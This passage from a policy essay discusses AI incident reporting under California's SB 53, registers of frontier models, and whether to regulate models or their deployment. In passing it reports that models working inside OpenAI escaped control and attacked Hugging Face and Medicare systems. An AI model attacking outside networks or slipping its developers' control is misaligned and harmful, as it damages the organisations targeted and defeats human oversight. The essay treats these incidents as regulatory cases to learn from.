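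The Hugging Face case supports this view. SB 53 defines reportable incidents precisely, but its definition did not cover the first large incident of the kind its drafters feared. A vaguer duty to report any serious loss of control would have covered it. The attorney general then turned to a ban on "unfair" business practices, a much more flexible rule, and the investigation produced a figure for incidents that OpenAI had not published.

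That flexible rule was useful because California has an official with the power to demand evidence and courts that can decide what "unfair" means. But it works slowly and after the event, and OpenAI could not have known in advance exactly what it required. The most sensible combination is probably a broad duty, a regulator with a right of access, and detailed tests in guidance that the regulator can replace. In a related argument, Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, says that law should also build the infrastructure for making rules, such as registers of frontier models and of autonomous agents. With a register, a regulator would at least know which models exist before one appears in somebody else's network.

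### Models or uses?

Others argue that governments should concentrate on how people use AI. Schwab and colleagues describe policy researcher Anton Leicht's argument that countries with no frontier developer can achieve more by governing deployment. He says that Europe keeps delaying its rules, that enforcement against American companies is politically fragile, and that no international agreement will bind a United States government that treats AI as a strategic asset.

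There are good reasons to regulate how AI is used rather than the models themselves. The same model can do far more damage controlling a power station than tutoring students, so the risk depends largely on the use. National regulators also have authority over the hospitals, banks and employers that use AI. Rules on models may have less effect than they appear to, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents only for countries that require them. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so a company that adopts them for Europe is likely to keep them elsewhere.

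The deployment view has a weakness, because the models that attacked Hugging Face and Medicare were working inside OpenAI and had no customer whose use a regulator could have restricted. Australia learned of the Medicare attack from an email. Rules on deployment can't prevent harm that occurs before deployment, and the countries harmed may have no say over the developer.

But a country without a frontier developer can still make access a condition of sale. It could test the products sold there in its own languages, and keep a model out of its hospitals and ministries until the developer lets an independent evaluator examine the incident records.
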